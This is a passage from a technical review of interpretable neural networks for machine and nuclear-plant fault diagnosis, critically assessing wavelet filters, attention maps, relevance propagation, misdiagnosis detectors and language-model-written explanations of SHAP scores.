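filter(*t*) = (1/√*s*) × wavelet((*t* − *u*)/*s*)

An engineer can convert the scale to a frequency. The Morlet wavelet, one of three shapes tested, oscillates at 5/(2π*s*) Hz if the scale *s* is in seconds, so a scale of 0.25 milliseconds corresponds to about 3.2 kHz.

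Training can adjust a wavelet's scale but not its shape, so the designers have to choose the shape, and a poor choice can make the network worse. The Laplace wavelet, which starts abruptly and fades like the sound of a struck bell, gave the best results. Networks with sine-wave filters did worse than an ordinary network on bearings and helical gears, probably because those filters suit steady tones.

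Chen, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *TFN*, addressed a problem with timing. The output of a single wave-shaped filter depends on whether its peaks line up with those of the signal. TFN (short for Time-Frequency Network) uses pairs of filters a quarter of a cycle apart and combines their outputs *a* and *b*:

strength = √(*a*² + *b*²)

A vibration that gives outputs of 1 and 0 will give 0 and 1 (or −1) a quarter of a cycle later, but its strength is 1 both times. The layer therefore outputs a map of each frequency's strength at each moment. Chen, Wang and colleagues tried three kinds of filter: a short wave of fixed length, a chirplet (a short wave whose pitch can rise or fall) and a Morlet wavelet.

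To read the trained layer, they calculated how strongly each filter passes each frequency and averaged the results over all the filters. Vibration data from a bearing test rig had four strong frequency bands. The chirplet network's average had peaks in all four and nowhere else, and the short-wave network's had two extra peaks. The Morlet network's average hardly changed during training and was hard to interpret.

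| First layer | Task | Accuracy (%) | Ordinary network (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SincNet | 462 speakers | 99.15 | 98.35 |
| WaveletKernelNet, Laplace wavelets | 7 bearing conditions | 99.91 | 89.59 |
| WaveletKernelNet, Morlet wavelets | 7 bearing conditions | 92.85 | 89.59 |
| Sine waves | 7 bearing conditions | 86.72 | 89.59 |
| TFN, Morlet wavelets | 10 bearing conditions | 98.96 | 90.02 |
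| TFN, short waves | 10 bearing conditions | 95.71 | 90.02 |
| TFN, chirplets | 10 bearing conditions | 94.25 | 90.02 |

All three TFN versions beat the ordinary network, which supports Rudin. Among the three, however, the harder a version was to read, the more accurate it was. Chen, Wang and colleagues also used only eight filters to get a clear picture but 128 to get the accuracies in the table, so the networks they read were not the ones that performed best.

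Part of the gain comes simply from adding a layer. On noisy data from an aerospace bearing, the original network reached 87.3 percent, and an extra layer of ordinary filters raised this to about 93. SincNet's filters reached 96.7 percent and TFN's 98.3. With only five training samples per condition, TFN reached nearly 75 percent, while the other networks stayed below 65. Training took up to 18 times as long.

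Qian Chen, the lead researcher on TFN, has since become more sceptical of designs with built-in interpretability. In the 2025 paper on CS-SHAP, Chen and colleagues argue that the constraints in these designs limit how far engineers can improve a network. The SHEP paper by Chen, Dong and colleagues adds that accuracy may suffer in complex settings. Neither paper tests these claims directly, and both promote post-hoc methods as the alternative. The comparisons in the table do not settle the question either, because most of the ordinary networks were small.

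TFN's peaks match the strong bands in the data, which shows that the layer passes those bands but not that the diagnosis depends on them. A strong band could come from the motor and be the same in every condition. The averaged picture is also the same for every diagnosis, right or wrong. Removing one band from a signal and checking whether the diagnosis changes would test this directly, but neither the WaveletKernelNet study nor the TFN study reports such a test.

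### A bearing defect at 107 Hz

A bearing's outer race is the ring around its balls, and each ball that rolls over a damaged spot on it causes an impact. NI's *Calculate Characteristic Frequencies and Orders* gives formulas for the number of impacts per turn of the shaft. For the outer race they reduce to

impacts per turn = (*N*/2) × (1 − (*d*/*D*) cos φ)

where *N* is the number of balls, *d* their diameter, *D* the diameter of the circle through their centres, and φ the angle at which they touch the race. With nine balls, a *d*/*D* of 0.2034 and an angle of zero, the result is 3.585.

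Case Western Reserve University's *Normal Baseline Data* gives a speed of 1,797 revolutions per minute for an unloaded test motor. That is 29.95 revolutions a second, so the defect produces about 107 impacts a second, or one every 9.3 milliseconds. At the three-horsepower load, the motor slows to 1,730 revolutions per minute and the rate falls to about 103 impacts a second. The formula assumes that the balls roll without slipping, so the actual rate may differ slightly.

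Suppose a network diagnoses outer-race damage and one of its SincNet filters passes 3,000 to 3,600 Hz. An engineer can confirm from the filter that ringing in this band reaches the later layers, but not which race is damaged, because inner-race damage can make the same machine ring at a similar pitch. The two defects differ in how often the impacts repeat, which is 107 times a second for the outer race and 162 for the inner.

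A filter tuned to 107 Hz would not solve this. The raw signal may contain little vibration at that frequency, because 107 Hz is how often the bursts repeat, not the frequency at which they ring. In the spectrum, the burst rate appears as a 107 Hz spacing between peaks on either side of the ringing frequency. The filters are also too short to span the gap between bursts. In the eight-filter version of TFN, the short waves cover 15 samples, or 1.25 milliseconds at 12,000 samples a second, so only the later, unreadable layers could detect the rate.

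Some networks may not use the rate at all. Li, Zhao and colleagues divided their bearing recordings into windows of about 10 milliseconds, a fifth of a turn at their shaft speed. A defect with 3.585 impacts per turn would produce at most one impact per window. Their bearing was of a different type and may have produced more, but hardly enough to show a rate. They also recorded each condition for two minutes and divided the windows at random between training and testing. The network may therefore have reached 99.91 percent by recognising how these particular bearings rang.

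The learned band is still useful for checking the machine. An engineer can filter the signal to that band, trace how the strength of the ringing rises and falls, and look for a peak at 107 Hz in the spectrum of that trace. A peak there means the outer race is probably damaged, whatever the network relied on. To test the network itself, the engineer could change the rate of the bursts in a recording from 107 to 162 a second without changing their pitch. The diagnosis should then switch to the inner race.

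Newer bearing networks would need the same test. *Rolling Element Bearing Fault Detection and Diagnosis with One-Dimensional Convolutional Neural Network* (2026) describes an ordinary first layer, with 64 filters of 100 samples each, as a coarse envelope detector, which traces the strength of the vibration over time. Filters of that length could learn to do this, but the design does not require it. *A Time-Frequency Dual-Domain Multi-Scale Convolutional Neural Network for Bearing Fault Diagnosis* (2026) adds a second branch that receives the signal's frequency spectrum. The network reached 92.5 percent accuracy with noise about 2.5 times as powerful as the signal. The inputs to that branch have known frequencies, but the filters that process them are ordinary.

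### The order of the sensors

A filter applied to a table of plant readings combines sensors that happen to be listed together, whereas one applied to a vibration signal combines successive moments. In the usual Tennessee Eastman list, the reactor temperature is between the reactor level and the purge flow, about 40 rows away from the reactor's cooling-water valve, which responds to that temperature.

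A filter three rows high cannot combine the temperature with the valve. Each further layer of such filters widens the span by two rows, so a single value would depend on both only after 21 layers. Pooling reduces the number of layers needed, and the final layers combine everything anyway, so an ordinary network can still learn the connection, but only in layers that nobody can read. The early filters are no easier to interpret, since they combine level, temperature and purge flow only because someone listed them in that order. Lee and colleagues' 32-by-32 grid of nuclear plant readings has the same problem.

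Lu and Al-Wahaibi (2022), in *Enhanced CNN with Global Features for Fault Diagnosis of Complex Chemical Processes*, mapped the correlations between 50 Tennessee Eastman variables and found many strong correlations between variables in distant rows. They added a second path to the network, in which a single layer reduces all 1,000 values in a window to ten numbers. The network combines these numbers with the output of the convolutional layers just before the final classification.

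The extra path helped small networks considerably and deep ones very little. Lu and Al-Wahaibi compared a network that had the extra path with an ordinary network 50 percent larger. Averaged over the 20 faults, the network with the extra path recognised 87.0 percent of cases and the larger one 86.7 percent. The extra path raised the recognition rate for Fault 3 from 67.0 to 73.1 percent but lowered it for Fault 12 from 79.1 to 74.5 percent. It makes the network more efficient but no more readable, because each of the ten numbers mixes 1,000 values.

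Regrouping the rows helps a reader more. The hierarchical dilated network groups sensors with similar readings, and a 2025 design by Shin and colleagues groups them by the layout of the plant. An engineer can recognise what the sensors in such a group have in common.

Another option is to treat each sensor as a separate channel, like the red, green and blue layers of a photograph. The filter then slides only through time and has its own weights for every sensor. Jiang and Zavala describe the calculation, which in simplified form is

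output(*t*) = Σ*ᵢ* Σ*ₖ* weight(*i*, *k*) × reading(*i*, *t* + *k*)

where *i* is the sensor and *k* the position within the filter. The order of the sensors makes no difference to the sum. A filter covering three moments and 52 sensors has 156 weights, each belonging to a named sensor, and an engineer could interpret it if only a few of them were large. Jiang and Zavala used channels for a drone-control problem, but their Tennessee Eastman network treated the variables as rows.

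### Attention maps with few fault samples

In *SCCAM*, Li, Peng and colleagues (2023) kept the early layers from mixing rows by using filters that cover a single cell of the table. Each filter multiplies a reading by a weight and adds a constant, so every cell of its output still belongs to one sensor at one moment. After two of these layers, the network has 32 processed versions of the table.

The next part is an attention module, which calculates weights from the incoming data. It gives each of the 32 versions a weight between 0 and 1, then does the same for each cell, and multiplies the values by these weights. Averaging the 32 weighted versions produces the readable part, a map with one value per sensor and moment. However, the module calculates the cell weights with a filter that can cover several neighbouring cells, so the order of the sensors can affect the result again.

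Li, Peng and colleagues designed SCCAM for plants with few recorded faults. They trained it with supervised contrastive learning, which teaches a network to give similar summaries to samples of the same fault. They made a noisy copy of each window of readings, and the network reduced each window to a short list of numbers. For each window *i*, training lowers

loss = −average over *p* of log [ exp(*s*(*i*, *p*)/τ) / Σ*ₐ* exp(*s*(*i*, *a*)/τ) ]

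Here *s* is the similarity between two lists, *p* runs over the other windows with the same label, *a* runs over all the other windows in the batch, and τ is a constant. Suppose τ is 1 and a window is compared with one window that has the same fault and two that have different faults. If all three similarities are 0, the fraction is 1/3 and the loss is 1.10. If the similarity to the same-fault window rises to 2 and the others stay at 0, the fraction rises to 0.79 and the loss falls to 0.24. In a second stage, a final layer learns to turn the lists into fault scores.

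They tested the network on ten Tennessee Eastman faults and normal running, after training it on 4,780 windows of normal running and three amounts of fault data. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Network | 4,780 windows per fault | 478 windows per fault | 20 windows per fault |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary convolutional network | 96.65 | 92.27 | 63.62 |
| Attention without convolution | 97.28 | 90.85 | 55.22 |
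| Both, with ordinary training | 97.21 | 93.17 | 9.09 |
| SCCAM | 98.00 | 94.70 | 72.16 |

With 20 windows per fault, adding attention to the convolutional network reduced its accuracy to that of a random guess among 11 conditions. SCCAM did much better, but Li, Peng and colleagues did not test its contrastive training without attention, so its advantage over the ordinary network may come entirely from that training. An accuracy of 72 percent would also be too low for a control room.

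Even with so little data, the maps gave the highest value to the stripper temperature for Fault 10 and to the reactor temperature for Fault 11. The group's SHAP study found the same nearest measured symptoms. Jiang and Zavala also found the reactor temperature most important for Fault 11, using integrated gradients on an ordinary network, so that result did not require the special design. A simulated water heater with five variables was a better test because the faulty steam valve directly affected a measured steam variable. The map ranked that variable first, although a random choice would have been right one time in five.

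SCCAM produces its map before it scores the faults, so the map is the same whichever fault an operator asks about, a problem it shares with Rudin's husky and flute example. Each average map covers all the test windows of a fault, including any the network mislabelled, and at this level of accuracy it mislabelled more than a quarter of all test windows. If the map highlights the stripper temperature even when the network names another fault, it describes the readings and does not explain the diagnosis. Li, Peng and colleagues show no separate maps for wrong diagnoses.

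The module multiplies its weights by processed readings, so high values on the map may also reflect large deviations in the readings. The SCCAM study includes neither a weight-randomization test nor a deletion test.

### Do attention weights explain a decision?

Researchers who study language models have argued about this since 2019. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace found that they could often substitute very different attention weights and get nearly the same output, so they concluded that the original weights could not be taken as the reason for that output. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation*, which the SCCAM paper cites in support of using attention. They argued that a network learns its attention weights together with its other weights, so substituting new ones afterwards reveals little about how the trained network works. They also argued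 that an explanation can be useful without being the only possible one.

Both sides' points apply to a plant classifier. Suppose the reactor temperature and the cooling-water valve both have a processed value of 1, with attention weights of 0.9 and 0.1. If the next layer multiplies the temperature by 0.1 and the valve by 5, they contribute 0.09 and 0.5 to the fault score. The valve contributes more than five times as much, but a map of attention weights would highlight the temperature. The attention weights are part of the calculation, but an engineer cannot interpret them without the layers that follow. In SCCAM, those layers are non-linear and combine all the cells.

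*Abnormal Event Detection in Nuclear Power Plants via Attention Networks* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2023) describes an attention-based network trained on seven simulated events in a gas-cooled reactor, using 20 signals. The explanations come from a separate module, which compares the readings with normal ones and lists the abnormal parameters. This list can help an operator check the plant's condition, but it does not depend on which signals the network relied on.

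### Prototypes and named symptoms

Operators work with symptoms rather than filter frequencies, and two other designs offer reasons in a more familiar form. A prototype network stores typical examples of each fault and scores a new case by its similarity to them:

score of a fault = Σ (weight of an example × similarity to that example)

For a tube leak, the display could show the current readings beside those from the most similar stored leak, and the operator could compare the curves. However, the network usually measures similarity after several layers of processing, so a high similarity may depend on features that the operator cannot find in the curves.

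A concept network first estimates a list of named symptoms and then makes the diagnosis from those estimates alone. Suppose it calculates

leak score = 0.3 × (charging flow is high) + 0.7 × (steam-side radiation is high)

and estimates the two symptoms at 0.9 and 0.2. The leak score is then 0.41. If the operator knows that the radiation monitor has failed, and a water sample shows radioactivity, the operator can set the second symptom to 1. The score rises to 0.97, and the operator can see exactly why.

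Researchers have begun to apply both ideas to machines. *Progressive Knowledge-Guided Large Language Model Framework for Bearing Fault Diagnosis* (2026) cites a prototype network for monitoring machine condition. *Explainable AI guided unsupervised fault diagnostics for high-voltage circuit breakers* (2025) cites a 2024 paper on concept networks for prognostics (predicting how a machine's condition will develop). No published study appears to test either design on nuclear plant faults or the Tennessee Eastman process.

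Concept networks would suit nuclear plants because the entry conditions in the abnormal operating procedures already list symptoms. But a network might learn to estimate "steam-side radiation is high" partly from charging flow, since the two rise together in simulated tube leaks. The symptom's name would then be misleading, and a failed radiation monitor could go unnoticed. Engineers can check for this by changing only the charging flow and seeing whether the radiation estimate changes. Where a procedure defines a symptom by a threshold, they can avoid the problem by comparing the reading directly with the threshold.

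## How are scores turned into reasons an operator can read and check?

A network with several hundred sensor inputs produces as many attribution scores for each diagnosis, too many for any operator to read. Designers of control-room displays therefore combine the scores by plant system, leave some out, or use a language model to describe them in sentences. These steps make an explanation easier to follow, but they can also remove evidence that the diagnosis is wrong. Some designers add checks that do not depend on the scores.

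### A plant-shaped image

The 2025 design by Shin and colleagues, which groups sensors by plant layout, covers every step from raw readings to a finished display. They used a simulator of a pressurized water reactor with two coolant loops and chose 391 parameters from 30 systems or components, including the charging system (14 parameters), the steam generators (10) and the essential service water system (6). They arranged the parameters as a 38-by-50-pixel image in which each system has a region that reflects its position in the plant. The image has 1,900 pixels, so some parameters appear several times to fill their system's region.

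Like Lee and colleagues' network, this one receives both current values and recent changes. Its first filters cover three by three pixels, so most of them combine readings from a single system. The network has 16 outputs, one for normal operation and 15 for abnormal events, including a steam generator tube leak, a charging line break and a loss of condenser vacuum.

After training on 425 simulated scenarios, the network reached 99.98 percent accuracy on 315 new ones. Two other networks received the same parameters as a one-dimensional list, one in random order (99.99 percent) and one grouped by component (99.98 percent). The plant layout therefore did not improve accuracy. Shin and colleagues wanted it mainly for the explanations, because they expected a network with related sensors side by side to concentrate on fewer places.

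### Layer-wise relevance propagation

To score the parameters, they used layer-wise relevance propagation, which works back from the output for the diagnosed event. At each neuron, it divides the neuron's relevance among the inputs in proportion to what each contributed:

relevance of *j* = Σ*ᵢ* [ *aⱼwⱼᵢ* / (Σ*ₖ* *aₖwₖᵢ* + ε) ] × relevance of *i*

Here *j* is a neuron or input in one layer and *i* is a neuron in the next. The value of *j* is *aⱼ*, and *wⱼᵢ* is the weight that connects it to *i*. The small number ε prevents division by zero. Unlike SHAP, the method uses no baseline and takes only one pass back through the network, so it is fast enough to explain a new diagnosis every second.

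Suppose a neuron has a relevance of 1 and three inputs. Charging flow contributes 6 to the neuron's sum, pressurizer level contributes 2, and a normal radiation reading contributes −4, so the sum is 4. Ignoring ε, the relevance scores are 1.5 for charging flow, 0.5 for pressurizer level and −1 for radiation.

For the display, Shin and colleagues used a version of the rule that counts only positive contributions, because they thought conflicting information could confuse operators. In the example, the positive contributions add up to 8, so charging flow gets 0.75, pressurizer level gets 0.25 and radiation gets 0. But a normal radiation reading is the best evidence against a tube leak, and an operator deciding whether to believe the diagnosis would want to see it.

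### Small losses in the deletion test

Shin and colleagues ran a deletion test on the scores, replacing up to ten of the highest-scored parameters with their values from a normal run. They summarised each result as the area under the performance curve over ten steps, where a lower area suggests a more faithful ranking. If performance means accuracy between 0 and 1, a network that lost no accuracy would have an area of 10. The last column of the table gives the average loss of accuracy on that assumption.

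| Input arrangement | Explanation method | Area | Average loss (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plant-shaped image | Layer-wise relevance propagation | 9.38 | 6.2 |
| List grouped by component | Layer-wise relevance propagation | 9.43 | 5.7 |
| List in random order | Layer-wise relevance propagation | 9.69 | 3.1 |
| Plant-shaped image | Grad-CAM | 9.60 | 4.0 |
| Plant-shaped image | Saliency mapping | 9.96 | 0.4 |

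All the losses are small, probably because many of the 391 parameters carry overlapping information. The comparison between the three explanation methods is fair because they all explain the same network. Relevance propagation found parameters that mattered more than those found by Grad-CAM or saliency mapping. Shin and colleagues did not delete ten random parameters for comparison, so the test doesn't show how much of the 6.2 percent loss is due to the ranking.

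The areas do not establish their other conclusion, that the plant-shaped image gives more faithful explanations than the randomly ordered list, because the areas come from different networks. The network with the random list may depend on more sensors, in which case losing ten would affect it less, however faithful its explanation was. Spreading the evidence over more sensors would even be an advantage in a plant where instruments fail. The image also barely differs from the list grouped by component, so most of any benefit comes from the grouping, not the map.

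### Essential service water and the tube leak

The relevance scores still highlighted places with no clear connection to the diagnosed event. Shin and colleagues removed these with multilevel flow modeling, which represents a plant as a set of stores and flows of mass and energy. For each abnormal event, they set one element of the model too high or too low. To represent a leak in the letdown line, for example, they lowered the flow from the reactor's cold leg to the letdown heat exchanger. Software then traced which other elements the change could affect, producing a tree in which each branch is one possible chain of consequences.

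The program gives each component the highest relevance score among its parameters, adds up these scores along every branch, and displays only the components on the branch with the highest total. Since no score is negative, a branch with more components tends to have a higher total. On the plant map, a larger red marker means higher relevance, and operators can select a component to see how its most relevant readings have changed.

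The study describes three cases, all of them correct diagnoses. For each one, it lists the three key systems before and after filtering.

| Diagnosed event | Before the flow model | After the flow model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Steam generator tube leak | Essential service water, steam generator, low-pressure feedwater heater | Steam generator, low-pressure feedwater heater, pressurizer |
| Loss of seal water to a coolant pump | Coolant pump, reactor, steam drying and reheating | Coolant pump, volume control tank, reactor |
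| Loss of condenser vacuum | Condensate system, low-pressure feedwater heater, essential service water | Condensate system, low-pressure feedwater heater, circulating water |

In every case, the flow model removed one of the three systems with high relevance. In the tube-leak case, it removed essential service water, which carries heat away from safety equipment and has no obvious connection to a leaking tube. The new list is more plausible. It includes the pressurizer, which is among the procedure's entry conditions, and keeps the feedwater heater even though the entry conditions don't include it. The filter therefore lets through unfamiliar evidence if the flow model contains a physical path to it.

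But the new list describes the network less faithfully. Essential service water had high relevance for two quite different faults, so the network may have learned a quirk of the simulator. Alternatively, relevance propagation may have overstated the system's relevance, or the flow model may lack a real connection. An engineer could test the first possibility by setting the system's six parameters to normal values and rerunning the classifier. If the diagnosis changed, the network would be relying on them. An operator who saw only the filtered map would have no reason to ask for this test.

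Shin and colleagues accept that the service water system "may be relevant to the model's diagnosis" of the lost condenser vacuum, but they removed its scores because the system does not directly help to cool the condenser and might interfere with the operator's reasoning. They point out that a network learns whatever separates the events in its training data, which can differ from the symptoms operators know, and that too much information can confuse them. This is a good argument for a simple main screen, but it doesn't justify discarding the removed scores, which engineers need before installation and operators may need when they doubt a diagnosis.

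Filtering would be more dangerous when the diagnosis is wrong. The program builds its tree from the event the network names, so if the network mistook a charging line break for a tube leak, the map would show a chain of tube-leak consequences. The filter would remove the readings that didn't fit a tube leak. A simple remedy would be to show the operator how much of the total relevance the filter has hidden. If that share is usually 10 percent and rises to 60 percent, the operator has a reason to doubt the diagnosis.

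No operators tested the display. Shin and colleagues say that a usability evaluation still has to be done.

### Networks restricted to procedure variables

Another way to keep an explanation within a procedure is to give the network only the variables that the procedure mentions. In *Abnormal State Diagnosis and Operator-centered Explanation Using XAI-based Deep Learning*, Koo, Kim and colleagues (2023) trained one convolutional network for each of 12 abnormal operating procedures. Each network received only its procedure's variables but classified the plant into one of all 13 possible states, including normal operation. A final model combined the networks' outputs into one diagnosis, and Grad-CAM highlighted the variables that were important in the diagnosed procedure's network.

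The combined system was 94.4 percent accurate on simulated data. An ordinary network that received all 41 variables reached 94.2 percent, but its explanation for one fault highlighted two variables that the procedure does not mention. Separate networks cannot highlight such variables, so no filter is needed to hide them.

However, the explanation covers only the network for the diagnosed procedure, while the final model used all 12. That network may have scored another fault higher and been outvoted. Operators would then see an explanation from a network that had produced a different diagnosis.

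### Seven panels on one screen

Cho and Lee put the network's reasons beside other information about the plant. They based their interface on a description of how operators think during an abnormal event, taken from a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission method for analysing human error and from the "decision ladder" of the engineer Jens Rasmussen. On this account, operators respond to an alarm by observing the plant, identifying its state and comparing possible explanations before they turn to a procedure. An interface that supplies only a final answer does not help them with most of this work.

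The screen has seven areas. Two are navigation bars, and a third shows the diagnosis as a procedure number and name on a yellow panel. Selecting it brings up other candidate faults with the network's confidence in each, and a button opens the procedure itself. A fourth area shows the time left before the reactor trips (shuts down automatically). A plant diagram colours systems red, orange or yellow according to how much they contributed to the diagnosis. A verification panel lists the procedure's entry conditions as true or false and adds a grey item whenever an automatic check finds a faulty sensor. The last area shows values, limits and trends for whatever the operator selects.

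Only some of this information explains the network. The rest comes from other calculations, and an operator could use part of it to catch a mistake.

| Information | Where it comes from | How it helps the operator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Candidate faults with confidence | The classifier's output | Shows which other faults the classifier scored highly |
| Contributing systems | Contributions to the diagnosis | Shows what the classifier relied on, if the scores are faithful |
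| Entry conditions | Readings compared with the procedure's limits | Checks whether the symptoms fit the diagnosis |
| Sensor validation | A separate check of the instruments | Warns that a reading may be false |
| Time to reactor trip | Readings that can trigger a trip | Shows how urgent the decision is |

Suppose the network mistakes a charging-line leak for a tube leak. The contribution diagram might colour the charging system red, which fits both faults. The entry condition for steam-side radiation could reveal the error, because it does not depend on the network's output and would be false. If the radiation monitor had failed and read high, the network and the entry condition would both be wrong in the same way. The sensor check might catch that failure, and so might a chemist's water sample, which does not use the monitor.

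An entry condition that is still false does not refute the diagnosis either. Early in a slow leak, the radiation reading may be rising but still below its limit. The operator can select the condition to see the trend, which is more informative than "false".

Cho and Lee want to offer several candidates instead of one confirmed diagnosis, but their layout shows the candidates only after the operator selects the yellow panel. This is a weakness because a hurried operator would see a single answer. The layout could show the second candidate next to the first whenever their scores are close, which would take little space. Cho and Lee plan to connect the module to a simulator and measure its effect on operators' situation awareness, response time and accuracy.

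### A second classifier for suspicious explanations

Relevance scores can also help detect a wrong diagnosis without anyone reading them. Shin and Lee (2024), in *Ensuring Trustable Results through Misdiagnosis Detection with Explainable AI*, assume that correct diagnoses of the same fault have similar patterns of relevance and that wrong diagnoses do not. They trained a second classifier, made of decision trees, to recognise the usual pattern for each of 15 abnormal events.

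Shin and Lee also trained the second classifier on examples of unsuitable patterns. To create these, they took the network's second-choice diagnosis for a sample, calculated the relevance scores as if that were the answer, and labelled the result as a misdiagnosis. In use, the system marks a diagnosis as untrustworthy when the second classifier's output does not match it.

The test used simulated readings with 5 percent random noise, whereas the training data had at most 1 percent. The diagnostic network had 391 parameters, as in the 2025 design, and was used on a similar plant layout. It was right only 85.76 percent of the time. This lower accuracy is a reason for caution about the 99.98 percent that the later network reached. The table shows how the second classifier judged the diagnoses. The numbers of correct diagnoses are calculated from the published percentages.

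| | Correct diagnosis | Wrong diagnosis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Marked untrustworthy | about 1,090 | 5,068 |
| Marked trustworthy | about 33,580 | 687 |

The system marked 88 percent of the wrong diagnoses as untrustworthy, but only 3 percent of the correct ones. If an operator ignored the marked diagnoses, 98 percent of the rest would be correct. The correct diagnoses also came from noisy data, so the method was not simply detecting noise.

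The warnings would be less useful with a more accurate network. Suppose the same detection rates applied to a network that was wrong once in 1,000 diagnoses. Out of 100,000 diagnoses, the system would flag about 88 of the 100 wrong ones and about 3,150 correct ones, so fewer than 3 percent of its warnings would be justified. Operators would probably learn to ignore them. Requiring a warning to last several seconds might help if false warnings are brief.

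All the errors in the test came from noise added to familiar faults. An unfamiliar event or a drifting instrument might produce a pattern that looks normal. In a fuller version of the work, *An approach to validating abnormal event diagnoses with Explainable AI*, Shin, Bae and Lee (2025) report catching about 80 percent of misdiagnoses in simulator data.

The verification method in the 2024 study uses the same readings as the network it checks, along with that network's internal values. It is therefore not independent in the way an entry condition is, although the study calls it an "independent verification mechanism". Relevance scores also contain information about the readings, so the second classifier may partly be making its own diagnosis. Training the same decision trees directly on the readings, and flagging every disagreement with the network, would show whether the relevance scores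 add anything. The study reports neither that comparison nor one with the simpler option of flagging diagnoses that have a low softmax score.

The warning does suit operators, who make the final judgment. Shin and Lee, in *An Approach to Establishing Operator Trust Through an Explainable Diagnostic Model*, argue that operators need extra information to judge independently when the network is wrong. If a diagnosis were marked "untrustworthy", they would know to start from the alarms and procedures, but the mark would not indicate what the right diagnosis might be.

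### Which reading makes the model unsure?

When Reddy and colleagues applied SHAP to uncertainty, their models were identifying human errors in data from a physical test bed. They measured uncertainty by entropy and mutual information. Entropy is high when a model divides its probability among several answers:

entropy = −Σ*ᵢ* *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*

where *pᵢ* is the probability of answer *i*. A model that is certain of a tube leak has an entropy of 0. If it gives a tube leak and a charging-line leak 50 percent each, its entropy is 1.

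Mutual information needs several models, or several versions of one model. In *Uncertainty-aware and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Identification of Human Errors*, Kotla (2023) describes using such a group, called an ensemble, on the same kind of problem. The calculation is

mutual information = entropy of the average answer − average entropy of the separate answers

Suppose two models each assign 50 percent to a tube leak and 50 percent to a charging-line leak. The average prediction has an entropy of 1 bit and so does each separate prediction, so the mutual information is 0. The readings are ambiguous under both models, and the operator needs another symptom to decide between the faults. Now suppose one model assigns 100 percent to a tube leak and the other assigns 100 percent to a charging-line leak. The average is still 50 percent each, but the separate entropies are 0, so the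 mutual information is 1 bit. The models have learned different rules for these readings, which often happens when the training data contained nothing similar.

SHAP can divide either measure among the sensors, just as it divides a fault score, but depending on the baseline, the result may lead the operator to check the wrong instrument. Suppose charging flow is high, radiation is normal, and the entropy is 1 because the model gives the two leaks equal probability. If the baseline is normal running, where the entropy is 0, SHAP assigns the whole score of 1 to charging flow and 0 to radiation, which has not changed. But the operator most needs to check the radiation monitor, because a failed monitor would explain why a real tube leak looked ambiguous.

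When the baseline is a clear tube leak, charging flow is the same in both cases, so radiation gets the whole score. Engineers could therefore calculate the scores against a typical example of each leading candidate diagnosis. This doesn't help when a model is confidently wrong, because there is no uncertainty to divide.

### Sentences written from SHAP scores

A language model can turn a table of scores into a paragraph, which may be easier to read than a chart. *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework* (Nanduri, Hussain and Bui, 2026) describes such a system for faults in electrical power lines. The language model receives the diagnosis, the highest-scored inputs, the direction of their effect and two measures of the scores' quality. Its instructions are to write five short points, including how the diagnostic model makes decisions and whether there are any worrying patterns.

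Asking the language model for this much can lead it to add things that are not in the table, because SHAP scores give little information about how the network combined the readings or why. The study measured the quality of the SHAP scores but did not check whether the sentences matched them or have readers test the text.

A written explanation can easily misstate the scores it is based on, as the study's discussion of a missed fault shows. The network's output ran from 0 for no fault to 1 for a fault. The six SHAP scores added up to −0.45, which brought the output from a baseline of 0.445 almost exactly to 0. Five of the six readings counted against a fault, but the discussion says the contributions seemed to point towards one, which would lead an operator to read the evidence the wrong way round.

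*An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026) looks for this kind of error in language-model text about SHAP tables from five datasets, none of them from a plant. He and Martens checked whether the text gave each input's rank, sign and value correctly. In an example about a student, the text put two inputs in the wrong order, reversed the effect of another and misreported a value.

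To fix this, they have a language model extract the rank, sign and value of each input from the text, then use ordinary code to compare these with the table. The model that wrote the text gets a list of the errors and tries again. With the best-performing model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, three rounds reduced the number of unfaithful texts, meaning those that differ from the SHAP table, by 90 percent. If the table itself is misleading about the network, a faithful text will be misleading too.

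Errors of sign matter most, and they may not be random. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) cites earlier evidence that language models can reverse the sign of scores that seem "counterintuitive". In a plant, a surprising score may be the only visible clue that the network has learned a quirk of the simulator. Reversing its sign would hide that clue, much as the flow model hid essential service water, but here an engineer would have no written rule to inspect.

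Explaining the scores in fluent text does not solve these problems. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, gave language models forecasts of a household's electricity use to judge, some with fluent explanations based on SHAP. In one task, the models estimated the size of the forecast's error. They were right 41.7 percent of the time with the SHAP scores and the forecasting model's past accuracy, and 39.2 percent when they also had the text, a difference that could easily be chance. The texts did not improve accuracy in any of five tasks, and they appeared to make the judges worse at spotting forecasts based on abnormal inputs. The judges were not people, so the results only hint at how operators would behave.

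### Detectors that decide and models that write

Designers can limit the damage by using the language model only to explain a diagnosis made by other methods. Klymenko (2026), in *Explaining Process, Instrument and Data-Path Causes in Plain Language*, tested this on simulated readings of a tank's level and a heated vessel's temperature. When a reading departed from normal, conventional detectors classified the cause as a process change, an instrument failure, data corruption in transit or undetermined. A language model then wrote a short explanation from that classification and the evidence for it.

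Before an operator sees the text, a program checks it against six rules. The text must have the right format and length, name the cause the detectors identified, and not assert a different one. Every number in it must appear in the evidence, allowing for rounding, and the recommended action must match that cause. If the text breaks any rule, or the language model fails to respond, the operator gets a standard message instead.

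Klymenko tried four language models on 260 incidents, running one of the models through two software frameworks. Of the 1,300 texts, 1,296 passed. Klymenko then rated 50 of the accepted texts and judged 46 of them faithful to the evidence. Three of the other four described growing noise as a constant bias, which would matter to a technician looking for the fault. The rule about numbers also doesn't check what a number refers to. Two texts gave 40 seconds as the time a sensor had been stuck, when it was the delay before the detectors reached a decision.

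The smallest model took about a quarter of a second but mostly repeated the definition of the cause, and quoted a measurement in only 14 percent of its texts. The largest quoted a measurement in 65 percent but took about 15 seconds. A display could show the standard message immediately and replace it when the longer text is ready.

The detectors were wrong in 26 incidents, and every accepted text repeated the wrong cause, as the rules require. A well-written explanation is therefore not evidence that the diagnosis is right. Letting the language models overrule the detectors would have been worse. The detectors chose the right cause in 90 percent of incidents, while the language models, given the same evidence without the detectors' decision, chose it in 47 to 59 percent. Klymenko's models were small enough to run on a single graphics card, and the best models of late 2026 might do better.

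### A sensor fault in a sodium loop

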